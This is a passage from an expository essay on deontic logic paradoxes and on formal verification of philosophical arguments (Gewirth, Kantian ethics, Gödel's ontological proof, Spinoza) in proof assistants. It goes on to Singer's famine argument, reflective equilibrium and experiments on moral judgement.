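4. He stays at home but tells them he is coming.

Jones goes in the best case overall. In the best case where he goes, he tells his neighbors, and in the best case where he stays, he says nothing. So all of Chisholm's sentences are true if Jones in fact stays at home and says nothing. The three duties are also independent, because a different ranking can make any one of them false while the other two remain true.

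On this approach, we can no longer infer a duty from a conditional duty and the fact that its condition holds. Jones is staying at home, and given that he stays, he ought not to tell his neighbours he is coming, but we can't infer that he ought not to tell them. He still ought to tell them, because he does so in the best case overall. Many defenders of this approach therefore allow the inference once the circumstance is settled, for example when the last bus has gone. That is sensible, but it requires a theory of when a circumstance counts as settled.

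Other logicians keep the inference from facts to duties but reject the inference from "he ought to go" and "if he goes, he ought to tell them" to "he ought to tell them". They say this conclusion describes only what Jones would ideally do. Forrester's case is hard for them because, although Doe could still spare his mother, their view gives him an actual duty to kill her gently just because he is going to kill her. Accepting both inferences without restriction brings the contradiction back.

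Dyadic logic also treats "if … ought" as a single idiom. In *Ifs and Oughts*, Kolodny and MacFarlane (2010) find it incredible that all known languages would happen to form the same idiom from their words for "if" and "ought". They also cite an example from Richmond Thomason that the dyadic operator cannot express: if John has promised to give up smoking, then either he ought to give it up or he will be released from his promise.

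David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre introduced a more radical repair, input/output logic, in 2000. It treats a norm as a pair consisting of a condition and a requirement. Unlike a sentence, this pair doesn't have to be true or false, which avoids Jørgensen's dilemma. The facts are the input, and the output is whatever the norms require given those facts. Jones's norms are "in any case, go", "if you go, tell them" and "if you stay, don't tell them". If he stays, the simplest version of the logic yields "go" and "don't tell them". It doesn't yield "tell them", because he isn't going.

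That output is consistent but hardly good advice. Some versions feed requirements back in as if they were facts, so "go" triggers "tell them", which again conflicts with "don't tell them". A later refinement sets aside any norms that conflict with the facts, which leaves only "don't tell them". The output then omits the duty Jones is violating, so we have to run the norms again without the facts to see what he did wrong. Norms that are not sentences also can't be combined with ordinary sentences, so Thomason's example is again a problem. Ross's paradox remains in the usual versions too, because their output includes everything that follows from a requirement.

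### The miners

The paradoxes so far concern duties that someone violates, but ignorance causes trouble too. Kolodny and MacFarlane discuss a case from Derek Parfit. Ten miners are all trapped in either shaft A or shaft B, and we don't know which. Flood water is rising, and we have enough sandbags to block one shaft. If we do, all the water runs into the other.

| Action | Deaths if the miners are in A | Deaths if they are in B |
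|---|---|---|
| Block shaft A | 0 | 10 |
| Block shaft B | 10 | 0 |
| Block neither | 1 | 1 |

If the miners are equally likely to be in either shaft, blocking one shaft leads to five deaths on average, while blocking neither leads to exactly one. So we ought to block neither. But it also seems true that if the miners are in A, we ought to block A, and that if they are in B, we ought to block B. Since they are in one or the other, it follows by cases that either we ought to block A or we ought to block B, which contradicts the conclusion that we ought to block neither.

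We could say that people ought to do whatever is best in light of all the facts, known or not. Then it is false that we ought to block neither shaft, since we know that blocking neither is not the best option. But this "ought" is useless to people who have to act without knowing the facts, and it implies that a driver ought to speed through a blind crossing whenever no car happens to be coming. If we say instead that people ought to do what is best given what they know, the two conditionals are false. Kolodny and MacFarlane object that this reading can't make sense of advice. Someone who knows where the miners are may tell us, "No, you ought to block shaft A", and she is disagreeing with us rather than making a claim about our evidence.

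Saying that "ought" has a different sense for each view doesn't help much either. The adviser would then be talking past us, and we would need further senses for advisers who know more than we do but less than everything. Moving O to the front of each conditional, so that it ought to be that if the miners are in A we block A, stops the original argument but not a similar one. In every acceptable world the miners are in A or in B, so we block one of the shafts, and therefore we ought to block one.

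Kolodny and MacFarlane conclude that modus ponens is invalid. In their theory, "ought" depends on a body of information, and an "if" clause temporarily adds to that information. "If the miners are in A, we ought to block A" is true because blocking A is best once we add that they are in A. But the miners can be in A without anyone knowing it. Then both premises are true, but the conclusion that we ought to block A is false relative to what we know. The rule works when we know the "if" clause is true, as we usually do when we apply it, so most everyday reasoning is unaffected.

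They support this with an example of Vann McGee's that doesn't involve "ought". Two Republicans, Ronald Reagan and John Anderson, ran in the 1980 American presidential election. If a Republican won, then if it wasn't Reagan, it would be Anderson. A Republican did win. But it doesn't follow that if Reagan hadn't won, it would have been Anderson, who was far behind the Democrat, Jimmy Carter.

In *A Remark on Iffy Oughts*, Willer (2012) accepts most of this theory but keeps modus ponens. He redefines a valid argument so that each premise adds to the information we use to judge what comes next. Once we accept the premise that the miners are in A, we judge the conclusion as if we knew where the miners were, so it is true that we ought to block A.

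This means giving up other rules. In ordinary logic, adding premises never makes a valid argument invalid. In Willer's logic, "it is not the case that we ought to block A" follows from itself, but not from itself together with "the miners are in A". Modus tollens, the inference from "if p then q" and "not q" to "not p", fails too. This is a good result here, because modus tollens would let us infer that the miners are not in A from the fact that it is not the case that we ought to block A, and we can't find out where the miners are by thinking about our duties. Willer must also give up reasoning by cases, or the original paradox would return.

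In *Modus Ponens and the Logic of Dominance Reasoning*, Charlow says there is a fairly broad consensus that a better definition of consequence, such as Willer's, answers Kolodny and MacFarlane's challenge. He then offers a new counterexample to modus ponens. In an earlier paper, *What we know and what to do* (2013), he argued that rejecting the rule seems to solve one version of the puzzle but is beside the point. The debate continues in Caso's *A Partition-Based Semantics for Deontic Modals* (2026), which returns to the same data.

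Kolodny, MacFarlane and Willer agree that we ought to block neither shaft, and they accept both conditionals. They disagree only about which rule to reject, and Willer himself raises the worry that this is a dispute about the words "logical consequence". The dispute matters less than it seems to for someone checking a moral argument, because on either view the inference is safe once we know the facts it depends on.

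### Choosing a logic

Checking an argument in any of these systems is mechanical. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre, 2019) presents LogiKEY, a framework for building deontic logics inside the proof assistant Isabelle. The user chooses a logic, formalises a moral or legal code in it, and tries the result on examples, while the software searches for proofs and countermodels. If an example comes out wrong, the user can revise either the moral or legal code or the underlying logic. The next section looks at moral theories encoded in this way.

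So the choice of logic works like a hidden premise. A program can confirm that in the standard system, a duty to post a letter implies a duty to post it or burn it, but it can't determine whether we should accept that implication. Logicians decide this partly by asking whether the inference seems good, as they did with Jones and Doe. Hansen quotes Ernest Sosa, who called this test a "control of commonsense" and thought there would be no end to the possible logics without it. This resembles extrinsic support for an axiom, except that the consequences being judged are often moral.

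Mathematicians have also disagreed about logic. Under the law of excluded middle, any statement is either true or false. Constructive mathematicians don't assume this law, because they accept a claim of the form "p or q" only if we have a way to find out which of the two holds. The standard example of a proof that relies on the law shows that an irrational number raised to an irrational power can be rational. If √2 to the power √2 is rational, it is an example. If it is irrational, raising it to the power √2 gives √2 squared, which is 2, so that is an example instead. Either way an example exists, but as in the argument about the miners, we have reasoned by cases without knowing which case holds, so a constructivist would want a different proof.

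Benzmüller, Kirchner and Pasetto (2026), in *Many Logics, One Methodology*, warn that proof assistants can turn excluded middle and the axiom of choice into "invisible assumptions". They accept that a large library has to make commitments, such as Mathlib's to classical logic, but they fear that later users, including AI systems, will mistake these for neutral. In Lean, at least, the commitment is easy to see. Lean's library derives excluded middle from the axiom of choice, so the command that lists a theorem's axioms will include choice if the proof depends on excluded middle.

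The two mathematical logics are also easier to reconcile than rival deontic logics. Constructive logic is classical logic without one law, so a classical mathematician can accept every constructive inference. In 1933 Gödel translated classical arithmetic into constructive arithmetic and so proved that classical arithmetic is consistent if constructive arithmetic is. In the dispute about Jones, by contrast, each camp accepts an inference that the other rejects. Deontic logic has no default system to fall back on, since logicians use the standard one mainly as a benchmark for their own proposals.

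A person who doubts all these systems can still check an argument in several of them. If the argument is valid in one serious candidate but not in another, the choice of system should be listed as a premise. The woman with two weddings to attend cannot describe her predicament consistently in the standard system, so anyone who wants to check her reasoning with it should first ask her whether she believes duties can conflict.

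## What happens when philosophical arguments are run through a proof assistant?

The American philosopher Alan Gewirth claimed to have derived morality from the bare fact that people act. In *Reason and Morality*, he argued that anyone who acts for a purpose contradicts themselves unless they accept that all other agents have rights to freedom and well-being. He called this the principle of generic consistency. If he was right, nobody has to take the principle on trust. *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories* (Fuenmayor and Benzmüller, 2019) encodes his argument in Isabelle to check whether it is valid.

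### Gewirth's argument for rights

They used a dyadic deontic logic by José Carmo and Andrew Jones, which copes with cases like Chisholm's. To this they added the philosopher David Kaplan's logic of words such as "I", because Gewirth argues in the first person. "I am here now" is true whenever anyone says it, although the speaker could have been elsewhere, and Kaplan counts such sentences as valid. "From every standpoint" has this sense below. In outline, the argument runs:

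1. I act for some purpose. (Premise. Anyone who does so is an agent)
2. My purpose is good for me. (Premise: people regard whatever they act for as good)
3. I need freedom and well-being for any purpose whatever. (Premise)
4. So my freedom and well-being are good for me from every standpoint. (Inference, using the premise that whatever I need for a good purpose is good for me too)
5. So it ought to be that I have them. (Inference, using the premise that anything possible ought to be, given that it is good for an agent from every standpoint)
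6. So it ought to be that I can have them. (Inference, using the premise that whatever ought to be ought to be possible)
7. So it ought to be that nobody interferes with them. (Inference, using the premise that a thing is impossible exactly when somebody interferes with it)
8. So I have a right to freedom and well-being. (Definition of a right)
9. So every agent has this right. (Generalisation, since "I" could be anyone)

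When Fuenmayor and Benzmüller tried to complete the proof, they found that they needed the extra premises in lines 5 and 7, which Gewirth had not stated. They also had to amend Kant's principle that "ought" implies "can". That principle is a theorem of their logic, but it implies only that I can have freedom and well-being, whereas line 7 is about what ought to be. They replaced it with the premise in line 6, "ought implies ought to can", which they think is closer to Gewirth's own wording.

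Isabelle checks the finished proof in under a second. Nitpick, a program that searches for small models, found one with a single person and two possible worlds, so the premises are consistent. Before adding these premises, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller had tested the axioms of the underlying logic the same way. Nitpick found a model of those too, but according to a comment in the source file, *Theory GewirthArgument*, another model finder, Nunchaku, found none. A failed search for a model is therefore weak evidence of a contradiction.

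The premise in line 5 is consistent but far too strong. In Carmo and Jones's logic, nothing is obligatory given a condition that cannot hold. Suppose that something possible, such as my wearing a hat, is not good for me from every standpoint. The condition in the premise then fails in every world, so there is no such obligation, and the premise is false. Anyone who accepts the premise must therefore accept that everything possible is good for everyone. The published proof uses this consequence to get the good purpose it needs for line 4. It never uses lines 1 and 2, so the conclusion would apply equally to a stone. It is also possible for me to lack freedom and well-being, so the same steps prove that I have a right to lack them. Nitpick did not detect the problem because this logic allows obligations to conflict.

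A small change seems to repair the argument. If the premise in line 5 applies only to things that really are good for the agent from every standpoint, the right to freedom still follows, but the right to lack it no longer does. The proof then needs lines 1 and 2, as well as Fuenmayor and Benzmüller's existing postulate that an agent is an agent from every standpoint.

Most critics of Gewirth have had other worries. Beyleveld, who has written a book defending the argument, admits in *The Principle of Generic Consistency as the Supreme Principle of Human Rights* (2011) that it has met with "widespread scepticism". He considers its first stage, roughly lines 1 to 4, the least controversial.

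Many critics reject the step from what I need to what ought to be. I may need a heart transplant to live, but I don't have to believe that I have a right to one. Alasdair MacIntyre objected that a claim to a right, unlike a claim to need something, makes sense only in a society with rules about rights. *If You Can Understand This Essay, Then You Have Moral Rights* defends a simpler version of Gewirth's argument. The philosopher who wrote it found MacIntyre's objections convincing until 2018 but now thinks they fail. The premise in line 7 is also doubtful, because an avalanche can take away my freedom without anybody interfering.

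According to *Gewirthian Prudence, Generic Agency, and Moral Rights* (2024), the step from prudential rights to moral rights has drawn the most criticism. I claim prudential rights because I need them for my own purposes, while moral rights are ones I must respect in other people. An egoist can admit that you have as much reason to claim rights as he has and still see no reason to respect yours. Someone else might claim special rights because of superior intelligence. In Isabelle this step is line 9, which is trivial because the formal language has only one "ought", and it isn't relative to any person. Line 5 has already used it to establish that my freedom ought to be, so extending this to everyone is easy, and the egoist would have to object to line 5 instead.

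### Kant's universal law test

Kant also wanted to base morality on reason alone. His formula of universal law tells people to act only on maxims that they could will everyone to act on. Singh (2022), in *Automated Kantian Ethics*, added this formula to Carmo and Jones's logic as an axiom, using about 100 lines of Isabelle. A maxim consists of circumstances, an act and a goal, as in "When short of cash, falsely promise to repay a loan, to get easy money." Singh follows the philosopher Christine Korsgaard, who holds that a maxim fails the test if it would no longer achieve its goal once everyone acted on it. The example fails because nobody would lend if everyone made false promises to lenders.

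Singh found that the axiom leads to a contradiction if it covers maxims such as "when I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast to eat breakfast". She therefore restricted it to "well-formed" maxims, whose circumstances don't already contain the act or the goal. She had not seen this restriction discussed in the literature. She thinks it makes philosophical sense because a maxim like the breakfast one cannot guide anybody's actions.

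Singh's main example is that lying is prohibited but joking is permissible. She had to define the difference herself: a lie achieves its goal only if someone believes it, while a joke does not depend on being believed. She also supplied a "convention of trust", the assumption that if everyone utters a certain falsehood, nobody will believe it. So if everyone lied, lies would stop working, but jokes would be unaffected.

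Isabelle accepted the proof that lying is prohibited, but the printed proof doesn't use this reasoning. It cites neither the definition of a lie nor the convention of trust, only the technical assumptions that the maxim has three parts, that its circumstances hold and that it is well-formed. The proof doesn't need anything else because of how "well-formed" is defined. To exclude the breakfast maxim, the definition only needs to require a possible world where the circumstances hold but the agent doesn't do the act, and one where they hold but the goal isn't achieved. The printed formula requires both of every world, so the circumstances always hold and the agent never does the act. Nobody therefore wills the maxim, and "If everyone willed it, it would fail" is true merely because its first half is false, as with the conditionals about Jones in the previous section.

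Every well-formed maxim therefore fails the test, including maxims about jokes. If "permissible" means "not prohibited", as it usually does, Singh's proof that joking is permissible must rest on contradictory assumptions. She had also tested her formalisation for eight properties that a Kantian theory ought to have, and it passed every test. Some of these tests check whether the system can prohibit certain acts, and a system that prohibits everything would pass them.

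Isabelle's proofs name the assumptions they use, so a reader can catch such mistakes by checking whether any premise that should matter is missing. In another case, about lying to a murderer who asks where his victim is, Singh herself noticed that the proof didn't use several of the assumptions she had supplied.

Even if the definition were corrected, the user would still have to choose the maxim. "When my name is John Doe, I will lie to get some easy ..." seems to pass the test, since a few lying John Does would not destroy trust. To exclude it, somebody has to judge that a person's name is morally irrelevant, and Singh acknowledges that her system can't make that judgement.

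### Gödel's proof that God exists

Kurt Gödel's argument for the existence of God contains a more famous contradiction. In a manuscript of 1970, he called a being God-like if it has every positive property. He did not define "positive", but he laid down axioms for it, including these:

- Of any property and its opposite, exactly one is positive.
- If a positive property necessarily brings another property with it, that property is positive too.
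- Necessary existence is positive.

An essence of a thing, in this manuscript, is a property that necessarily brings with it every property the thing has. A thing exists necessarily if, for each of its essences, there must be something that has it. Gödel forgot to add that a thing must have its own essence, and the axioms contradict each other as a result:

1. Nothing can differ from itself. So it is true, though only because there are no cases, that whatever differs from itself has every other property. Differing from itself is therefore an essence of everything. (Definition of essence)
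2. If anything existed necessarily, there would have to be something that differs from itself. So nothing exists necessarily. (Definition of necessary existence)
3. Necessary existence is positive. (Axiom)
4. But nothing has it, so it too brings every property with it, and every property is positive. (Axiom)
5. A property and its opposite are then both positive, which is impossible. (Axiom)

A study presented in 2016 reported that an automated theorem prover had found the contradiction. Anybody can check these five lines, but apparently nobody had noticed the problem in more than forty years. (Worlds from which no other world is possible need a separate argument.) The logician Dana Scott's version of the argument, also from 1970, requires a thing to have its essence, and provers have verified that this version is valid. According to *Proofs Without Nominals* (Benzmüller 2026), Gödel had included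 this requirement in an earlier version.

Benzmüller (2026), in *Gödel's and Scott's Variants of the Ontological Argument in Lean 4*, translated thirty files about these arguments from Isabelle into Lean. He wrote the Lean proofs with the help of Anthropic's chatbot Claude, but readers don't have to trust Claude. The kernel checks the proofs, and another program confirmed that all 548 statements match the originals. Lean's command for listing axioms then shows which postulates each proof uses:

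| Result | Postulates the Lean proof uses |
|---|---|
| Gödel's 1970 axioms contradict each other | The three axioms above, and at least one possible world |
| There is at most one God-like being (Scott) | Only the axiom about opposites |
| Every positive property is one that something could have (Scott) | The axioms about opposites and about what a property brings with it |
| A God-like being necessarily exists (Scott) | All five of Scott's axioms, and symmetry |
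| Everything true is necessarily true (Scott) | All five of Scott's axioms, and symmetry |

A list of the assumptions a proof uses may include more than the theorem needs. In one version of the argument, the Isabelle and Lean proofs that a God-like being is possible both used symmetry, which means that if one world is possible from the standpoint of another, the second is also possible from the standpoint of the first. Benzmüller later found a proof without it. Scott's existence theorem does need symmetry, or something in its place, since the model finder Nitpick found models in which the theorem fails without it. Lean has no such model finder, so the Lean port only records Nitpick's results as comments.

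The last two rows show a problem for anyone who wants to use the argument: the postulates that prove God's existence also prove that nothing could have been otherwise. Anyone who believes it could have rained yesterday, when it didn't, has to reject at least one of those postulates.

Gödel's wording is also ambiguous. One of his axioms says that if two properties are positive, so is the property of having both, and he noted that it holds for "any number of summands", which may or may not include zero. If it does, there is a very quick proof that a God-like being exists, because if there were none, the axiom would make that absence a positive property. Benzmüller considers this proof too easy and requires at least two different properties. In one of the two repaired versions of Gödel's axioms, this change makes it provable that a God-like being is impossible, unless one also weakens another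 clause.

### Spinoza's fifth proposition

Spinoza modelled his *Ethics* (1677) on Euclid, with definitions, axioms and numbered propositions. Proposition V of Part I is that no two substances share the same nature or attribute. Jonathan Bennett objected in 1984 that Spinoza's argument could show at most that two substances cannot share all their attributes. Michael Della Rocca replied in 2008 that the proposition follows from the principle of sufficient reason, that everything has an explanation. If two substances are distinct, something must explain why, and only a difference in attributes could.

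Nakamura (2026), in *Bennett's Conjecture in Lean 4*, tested this reply. The formal version of Della Rocca's premise is that any two distinct substances differ in at least one attribute. A six-line proof derives from it that substances with all the same attributes are identical, which is as far as Bennett thought the argument could go. To show that the full proposition does not follow, Nakamura built a countermodel, a structure in which the premise is true and the proposition false. It has four elements, two substances and two attributes:

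| | Thought | Extension |
|---|---|---|
| Substance A | Yes | Yes |
| Substance B | Yes | No |

The labels "thought" and "extension" come from Spinoza's examples of attributes, while Nakamura's model uses neutral labels. The substances differ in extension, so the premise is true, but they share thought, so Proposition V is false. Anything derivable from the premise is true in every structure where the premise is true, so Proposition V can't be derived from it. Lean confirms that the model has these properties, but a reader can also check them in the table.

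The paper's abstract describes the model as also satisfying Spinoza's stated axioms, but Nakamura later concedes that it does not. Two of the auxiliary axioms in the formalisation are that attributes are conceived through themselves and that whatever is conceived through itself is in itself. Spinoza defines a substance as something that is in itself and conceived through itself, so these axioms make every attribute a substance, but the model keeps attributes and substances separate. The countermodel therefore shows that Della Rocca's premise alone does not imply Proposition V. Nakamura expects a richer model to show that the premise still does not imply it when the other axioms are added, but has not built one. Della Rocca could reply that his principle is stronger than the formal premise. Nakamura tried the version "any two distinct things differ in some property", but it is trivially true,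 since being identical to the first thing is a property that the second lacks.

### Matching the text

In mathematics, a formal statement can be correct but not match the intended problem, as with Erdős's problem 124, where the 1996 paper showed what he had meant. Philosophers often have no such text to consult. Spinoza's Latin for "nature or attribute" is *naturae sive attributi*, and *sive* can mean "that is to say" or "or else". Nakamura chose the first reading. On the second reading, Proposition V contains two claims, and the countermodel refutes the derivation of only one.

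The names in a formal file can mislead too. An earlier draft of Nakamura's work contained a theorem named `A12_full_NOT_demotable_from_PSR_alone`, which sounds like the result about Proposition V. Its statement was just "True", which is trivial to prove. Nakamura removed it because readers might have taken it for a verified result.

Even a faithful translation leaves open whether to accept the premises. Spinoza's argument that God is the only substance needs the premise that God has every attribute that any substance has. Nakamura derived this premise in Lean from two others, that every such attribute belongs to some god and that there is only one god. A follower of Della Rocca might say that the derivation explains the original premise. Bennett's followers might answer that it just moves the disputed assumption into the claim that there is only one god, which someone who doubts Spinoza's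 conclusion has little reason to accept.

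## What happens when a valid moral argument has a conclusion people reject?

Some philosophical arguments have conclusions that would cost people money to act on. By November 1971, Britain had given £14.75 million to help nine million refugees from East Bengal who were short of food and shelter. Its share of the cost of developing Concorde, a supersonic airliner, already exceeded £275 million. In *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, the Australian philosopher Peter Singer (1972) argued that ordinary people in rich countries were at fault as well as governments, and that they ought to give away far more than almost any of them do.

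### Singer's argument

Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. Suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad. (Premise, moral)
2. If we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to prevent it. (Premise, moral)
3. We can prevent some of this suffering and death without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance. (Premise, mostly factual)
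4. So we ought to prevent some of it. (Inference, from lines 1 to 3)

This argument is valid. Any single death that line 3 covers is bad, by line 1, and we can prevent it without giving up anything nearly as morally important, so by line 2 we ought to prevent it. The inference is modus ponens, and the case of the trapped miners is no reason to distrust it here, because Singer's readers know the relevant facts.

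The best-known version, from Singer's book *The Life You Can Save* (2009), concludes more specifically that anyone who doesn't donate to aid agencies is doing something wrong. Luczak (2025), in *Rethinking Singer*, points out that this version is invalid, though even critics have called it valid. A person might prevent the same suffering by volunteering, giving blood or campaigning for better policies. To make the argument valid, Luczak adds the premise that we ought to help in the most effective way. He then rejects this premise because it would make people abandon the commitments that make them who they are.

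A weaker premise would also fill the gap. Suppose a nurse volunteers every weekend but still has money for clothes she doesn't need. If that money could prevent a death she won't otherwise prevent, then by line 2 she is wrong to keep it.

### Accepting the conclusion or denying a premise

Validity rules out only accepting all three premises while denying the conclusion, line 4. A reader who is sure that line 4 is false therefore has to deny at least one premise.

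The same is true of degrees of confidence. Suppose a reader has no doubts about lines 1 and 3. Line 2 then implies line 4, so the reader should be at least as confident of line 4 as of line 2. If they are 90 per cent sure of line 2, they can be at most 10 per cent sure that line 4 is false. A reader who starts out 90 per cent sure of line 2 and 80 per cent sure that line 4 is false has to lower at least one of these figures, but the argument doesn't determine which.

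Singer wrote that unless someone rejects his principle or finds a fault in his reasoning, the conclusion must stand, "however strange it appears". His most famous example is a man who sees a child drowning in a shallow pond and can save it, though he will get his clothes muddy. Harman (2010) observes in *Is it Reasonable to “Rely on Intuitions” in Ethics?* that some readers become convinced that if the man must save the child, then we must all give regularly to distant strangers. They are sure we needn't, so they conclude that he needn't save the child either.

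Most critics want to keep the duty to the child and deny another part of the argument. According to Luczak, they usually deny line 2, though some deny line 3. One tempting objection is invalid. Its premises are that the refugees would have enough if everyone in my position gave £5, and that there is no reason why I should give more than others in my position. Its conclusion is that I needn't give more than £5. Singer replied that this shows only that I needn't give more than £5 *if* everyone else gives £5, and others don't.

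### The pond and the bank

The 1972 article presents the pond only as an application of line 2, but philosophers usually treat it as evidence for line 2. Almost everyone agrees that the man ought to wade in, and line 2 would explain why. Singer also argued that two obvious differences between the child and the refugees don't matter. Distance doesn't make a person's death less bad, and the man's duty doesn't shrink if other people are standing around the pond doing nothing.

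Timmerman (2015), in *Sometimes there is nothing wrong with letting a child drown*, grants both points but thinks the example leaves out something important. Readers assume that the man has rarely had to make such a rescue and won't have to again, whereas someone with money to spare can always save another life. Timmerman therefore describes a woman, Lisa, who is being robbed by hackers. They take $200 from her bank account every five minutes until she appears at the bank in person. On her way there she passes hundreds of shallow ponds, each with a drowning child in it. Pulling out each child takes her about five minutes, and the rest will drown once she enters the bank. The same thing happens every day for the rest of her life.

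Eight hours of rescues would cost Lisa $19,200. Line 2 requires her to continue until she has almost nothing left except what she needs for a healthy life, and she can never rebuild her savings, because the children are there again the next day. Timmerman thinks she must save a great many of them. But he also thinks that, at least once in the next 80 years, it is permissible for her to stop the hackers early enough to afford an evening at the theatre. Line 2 allows no exceptions, so one such evening is enough to make it false.

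A defender of line 2 can insist that Lisa may never go to the theatre. Timmerman expects this answer from impartial consequentialists, who judge actions by their results and count everyone's welfare equally. But Singer wanted to convince people who don't already hold that theory. Logins (2016), in *Save the children!*, also criticized the example. Timmerman (2018), in *Save (some of) the Children*, replied that one of Logins's criticisms rests on a common misunderstanding of Singer's argument.

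A more promising reply is to retreat to a weaker principle that Singer also proposed: if we can prevent something *very* bad without sacrificing anything morally significant, we ought to do it. If we consider each of Lisa's evenings at the theatre separately, she must give up all of them, because one evening is hardly significant. But a lifetime without any such pleasure is a significant loss, so she may keep some evenings if we count them together. Singer allowed that the weaker principle might not require people to make themselves nearly as poor as the refugees, but he thought it would still end most spending on luxuries.

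The weaker principle, by contrast, is too easy to satisfy. The philosopher John Arthur objected that "morally significant" means little without a whole ethical theory to define it. In a postscript, Singer conceded that someone could consider fashionable clothes morally significant without being obviously irrational. He still preferred the stronger principle, so the Lisa case remains a problem for his view.

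### Sidgwick's four tests

One way to decide between a principle and a contrary judgement is to examine the principle's credentials. Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian philosopher whom Singer admires, set four conditions in *The Methods of Ethics* for treating a statement as self-evident. Here they are applied to line 2:

1. Its terms must be clear and precise. ("Comparable moral importance" is neither, for the reason Arthur gave.)
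2. It must still seem self-evident after careful reflection, and not just because of habit or authority. (Many readers will start to doubt it when they think about Lisa.)
3. It must be consistent with other statements that seem self-evident. (It conflicts with the claim that people may give their own projects extra weight, if that is self-evident.)
4. Other competent judges must not deny it. (Many moral philosophers do.)

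Harman's view of disagreement would make the fourth condition unnecessary. She argues that someone with good reasons for a moral belief still has those reasons after learning that equally thoughtful people disagree. Sidgwick thought that at least one side must be mistaken, and that people should be less confident if they have no more reason to suspect an error in the other side's view than in their own.

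Sidgwick found that most rules of everyday morality fail his tests too. The principles he thought passed are more abstract. One is that, from the point of view of the universe, one person's good matters no more than another's. This seems to support line 2, but only if each of us ought to aim at everyone's good. Sidgwick could not show that this duty overrides a person's reason to pursue their own happiness.

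Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Singer have since developed his theory. *A Critique of A Priori Moral Knowledge* (Lane 2018) argues that either we can't know some of the basic principles of such theories by reflection alone, or the principles are too indefinite to support moral knowledge. A principle could also pass all four tests and still be false. The idea that every property determines a set would have done well on them until Russell derived a contradiction from it.

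### Reflective equilibrium

The main alternative is to let judgements about cases and principles count against each other. Nelson Goodman, an American philosopher, described this method in 1955 as a way of justifying rules of logic. We change a rule if it permits an inference we are unwilling to accept, and we reject an inference if it breaks a rule we are unwilling to change. Goodman thought this mutual adjustment was the only justification either could have. Deontic logicians follow the same method when they revise a system because it implies that someone who ought to post a letter ought to post it or burn it.

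John Rawls applied the method to ethics in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and called the result reflective equilibrium. We begin with our considered judgements, the ones we make calmly, confidently and with nothing to gain. We then look for principles that explain them. When a principle and a judgement conflict, we revise one of them, and we continue until our principles and judgements fit together.

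Suppose we begin with the judgement that the man must save the child, and adopt line 2 to explain it. Line 2 implies that Lisa may never go to the theatre, which we can't accept, so we add an exception for people who have already given up a large part of what makes their lives worth living. The revised principle fits both cases, but it also permits someone who has given away most of her income to walk past a drowning child on her way home, so we have to revise it again. A reader with more faith in line 2 could have kept it and given up the judgement about Lisa instead. Both readers may reach an equilibrium, and the method does not determine which of them is right.

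In 1974 Singer objected that the method gives our existing judgements too much authority. He thought many of them come from religions we no longer believe in, strange attitudes to sex, or customs that once helped a group to survive. If so, the method only makes our prejudices consistent with each other. A slave owner could bring his principles into line with his judgements and still be wrong about slavery.

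Rawls's defenders, notably Norman Daniels, reply that this is true only of a narrow version of the method. In wide reflective equilibrium, we must also consider rival moral theories, the arguments for them, and what we know about people and societies. The slave owner would have to explain why he thinks slaves matter less, despite evidence that they think and suffer as he does, and consider that he profits from this belief. This is a good answer to the claim that the method protects prejudice, though it doesn't guarantee that he will change his mind. Singer responded in 2005 that he had no objection to a version wide enough to let us discard all our ordinary moral beliefs, but that such a version would no longer be a distinctive method.

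Although Singer distrusts judgements about cases, Timmerman defends Singer's use of the pond because it is meant to show readers what they already believe, whether or not that belief is reliable. But Lisa's case can serve the same purpose, and readers who dismiss their judgement about her as unreliable should be equally suspicious of their judgement about the pond. Singer's confidence in line 2 seems to come from the principle itself, since he is less sceptical of intuitions about abstract principles.

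It is hard to see why principles should be exempt. Harman expects that surveys would find just as much disagreement about general moral claims as about cases. *Conclusion*, a set of lecture notes on moral psychology, builds on work by the psychologist Joshua Greene to take the sceptical argument further. It concludes that if the aim of an argument is knowledge, its premises can't include uninferred judgements about particular cases or uninferred principles that are open to debate. That would exclude both Lisa's evening at the theatre and line 2.

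### Experiments on philosophers and students

In a study published in 2012, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman tested how stable these judgements are. They gave moral puzzles, including trolley cases, in varying orders to 324 professional philosophers, about 750 other academics and 1,400 people outside universities. The order affected the philosophers' answers about as much as everyone else's, though it would have made no difference if people judged each case purely on its merits. It also affected whether the philosophers afterwards accepted certain general principles. In a second study, in 2015, the effects were no smaller among philosophers who claimed expertise on the issues, or among people who had to pause and think about other versions of the case.

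The result about principles is bad news for Singer, because it suggests that relying on principles instead of cases does not avoid the problem. It also raises the possibility that people's view of line 2 would depend on whether they read about Lisa or the pond first. But Schwitzgebel and Cushman found a shift in a group's answers, and many individuals may still have stable views. The shift also doesn't show which order, if either, leads to the right answer.

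Other experiments have examined whether an argument can persuade people to accept an unwelcome conclusion. In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to study either the ethics of eating meat or charitable giving. Each student read an article, could watch a video, and joined a 50-minute discussion. Afterwards, 43 per cent of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29 per cent of the charitable giving group.

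The researchers also looked at what students bought on campus. An early report by Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2019) covered 5,981 purchases of at least $4.99. The share of purchases containing meat fell from 52 to 45 per cent in the meat group and stayed at 52 per cent in the other group. Schwitzgebel (2021), in *Yep, It Replicates!*, reports a fall from 28 to 25 per cent for the same experiment, presumably because that figure includes cheaper purchases such as snacks and drinks.

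Schwitzgebel had predicted no effect and later suspected that the video had done more than the reasoning. His co-author Bradford Cokelet took the result as evidence that reason can be "in the driver's seat for some people", as Daily Nous' *Moral Philosophy Courses Can Change Students’ Behavior* reports. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2023) tested the video's effect in a follow-up, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*. They had 730 students read and discuss an argument by James Rachels, the philosopher who contrasted mathematical proof with ethics. Its main premise, that causing pain is wrong without a good enough reason, is close to the one about needless suffering. Half the students also watched footage from factory farms.

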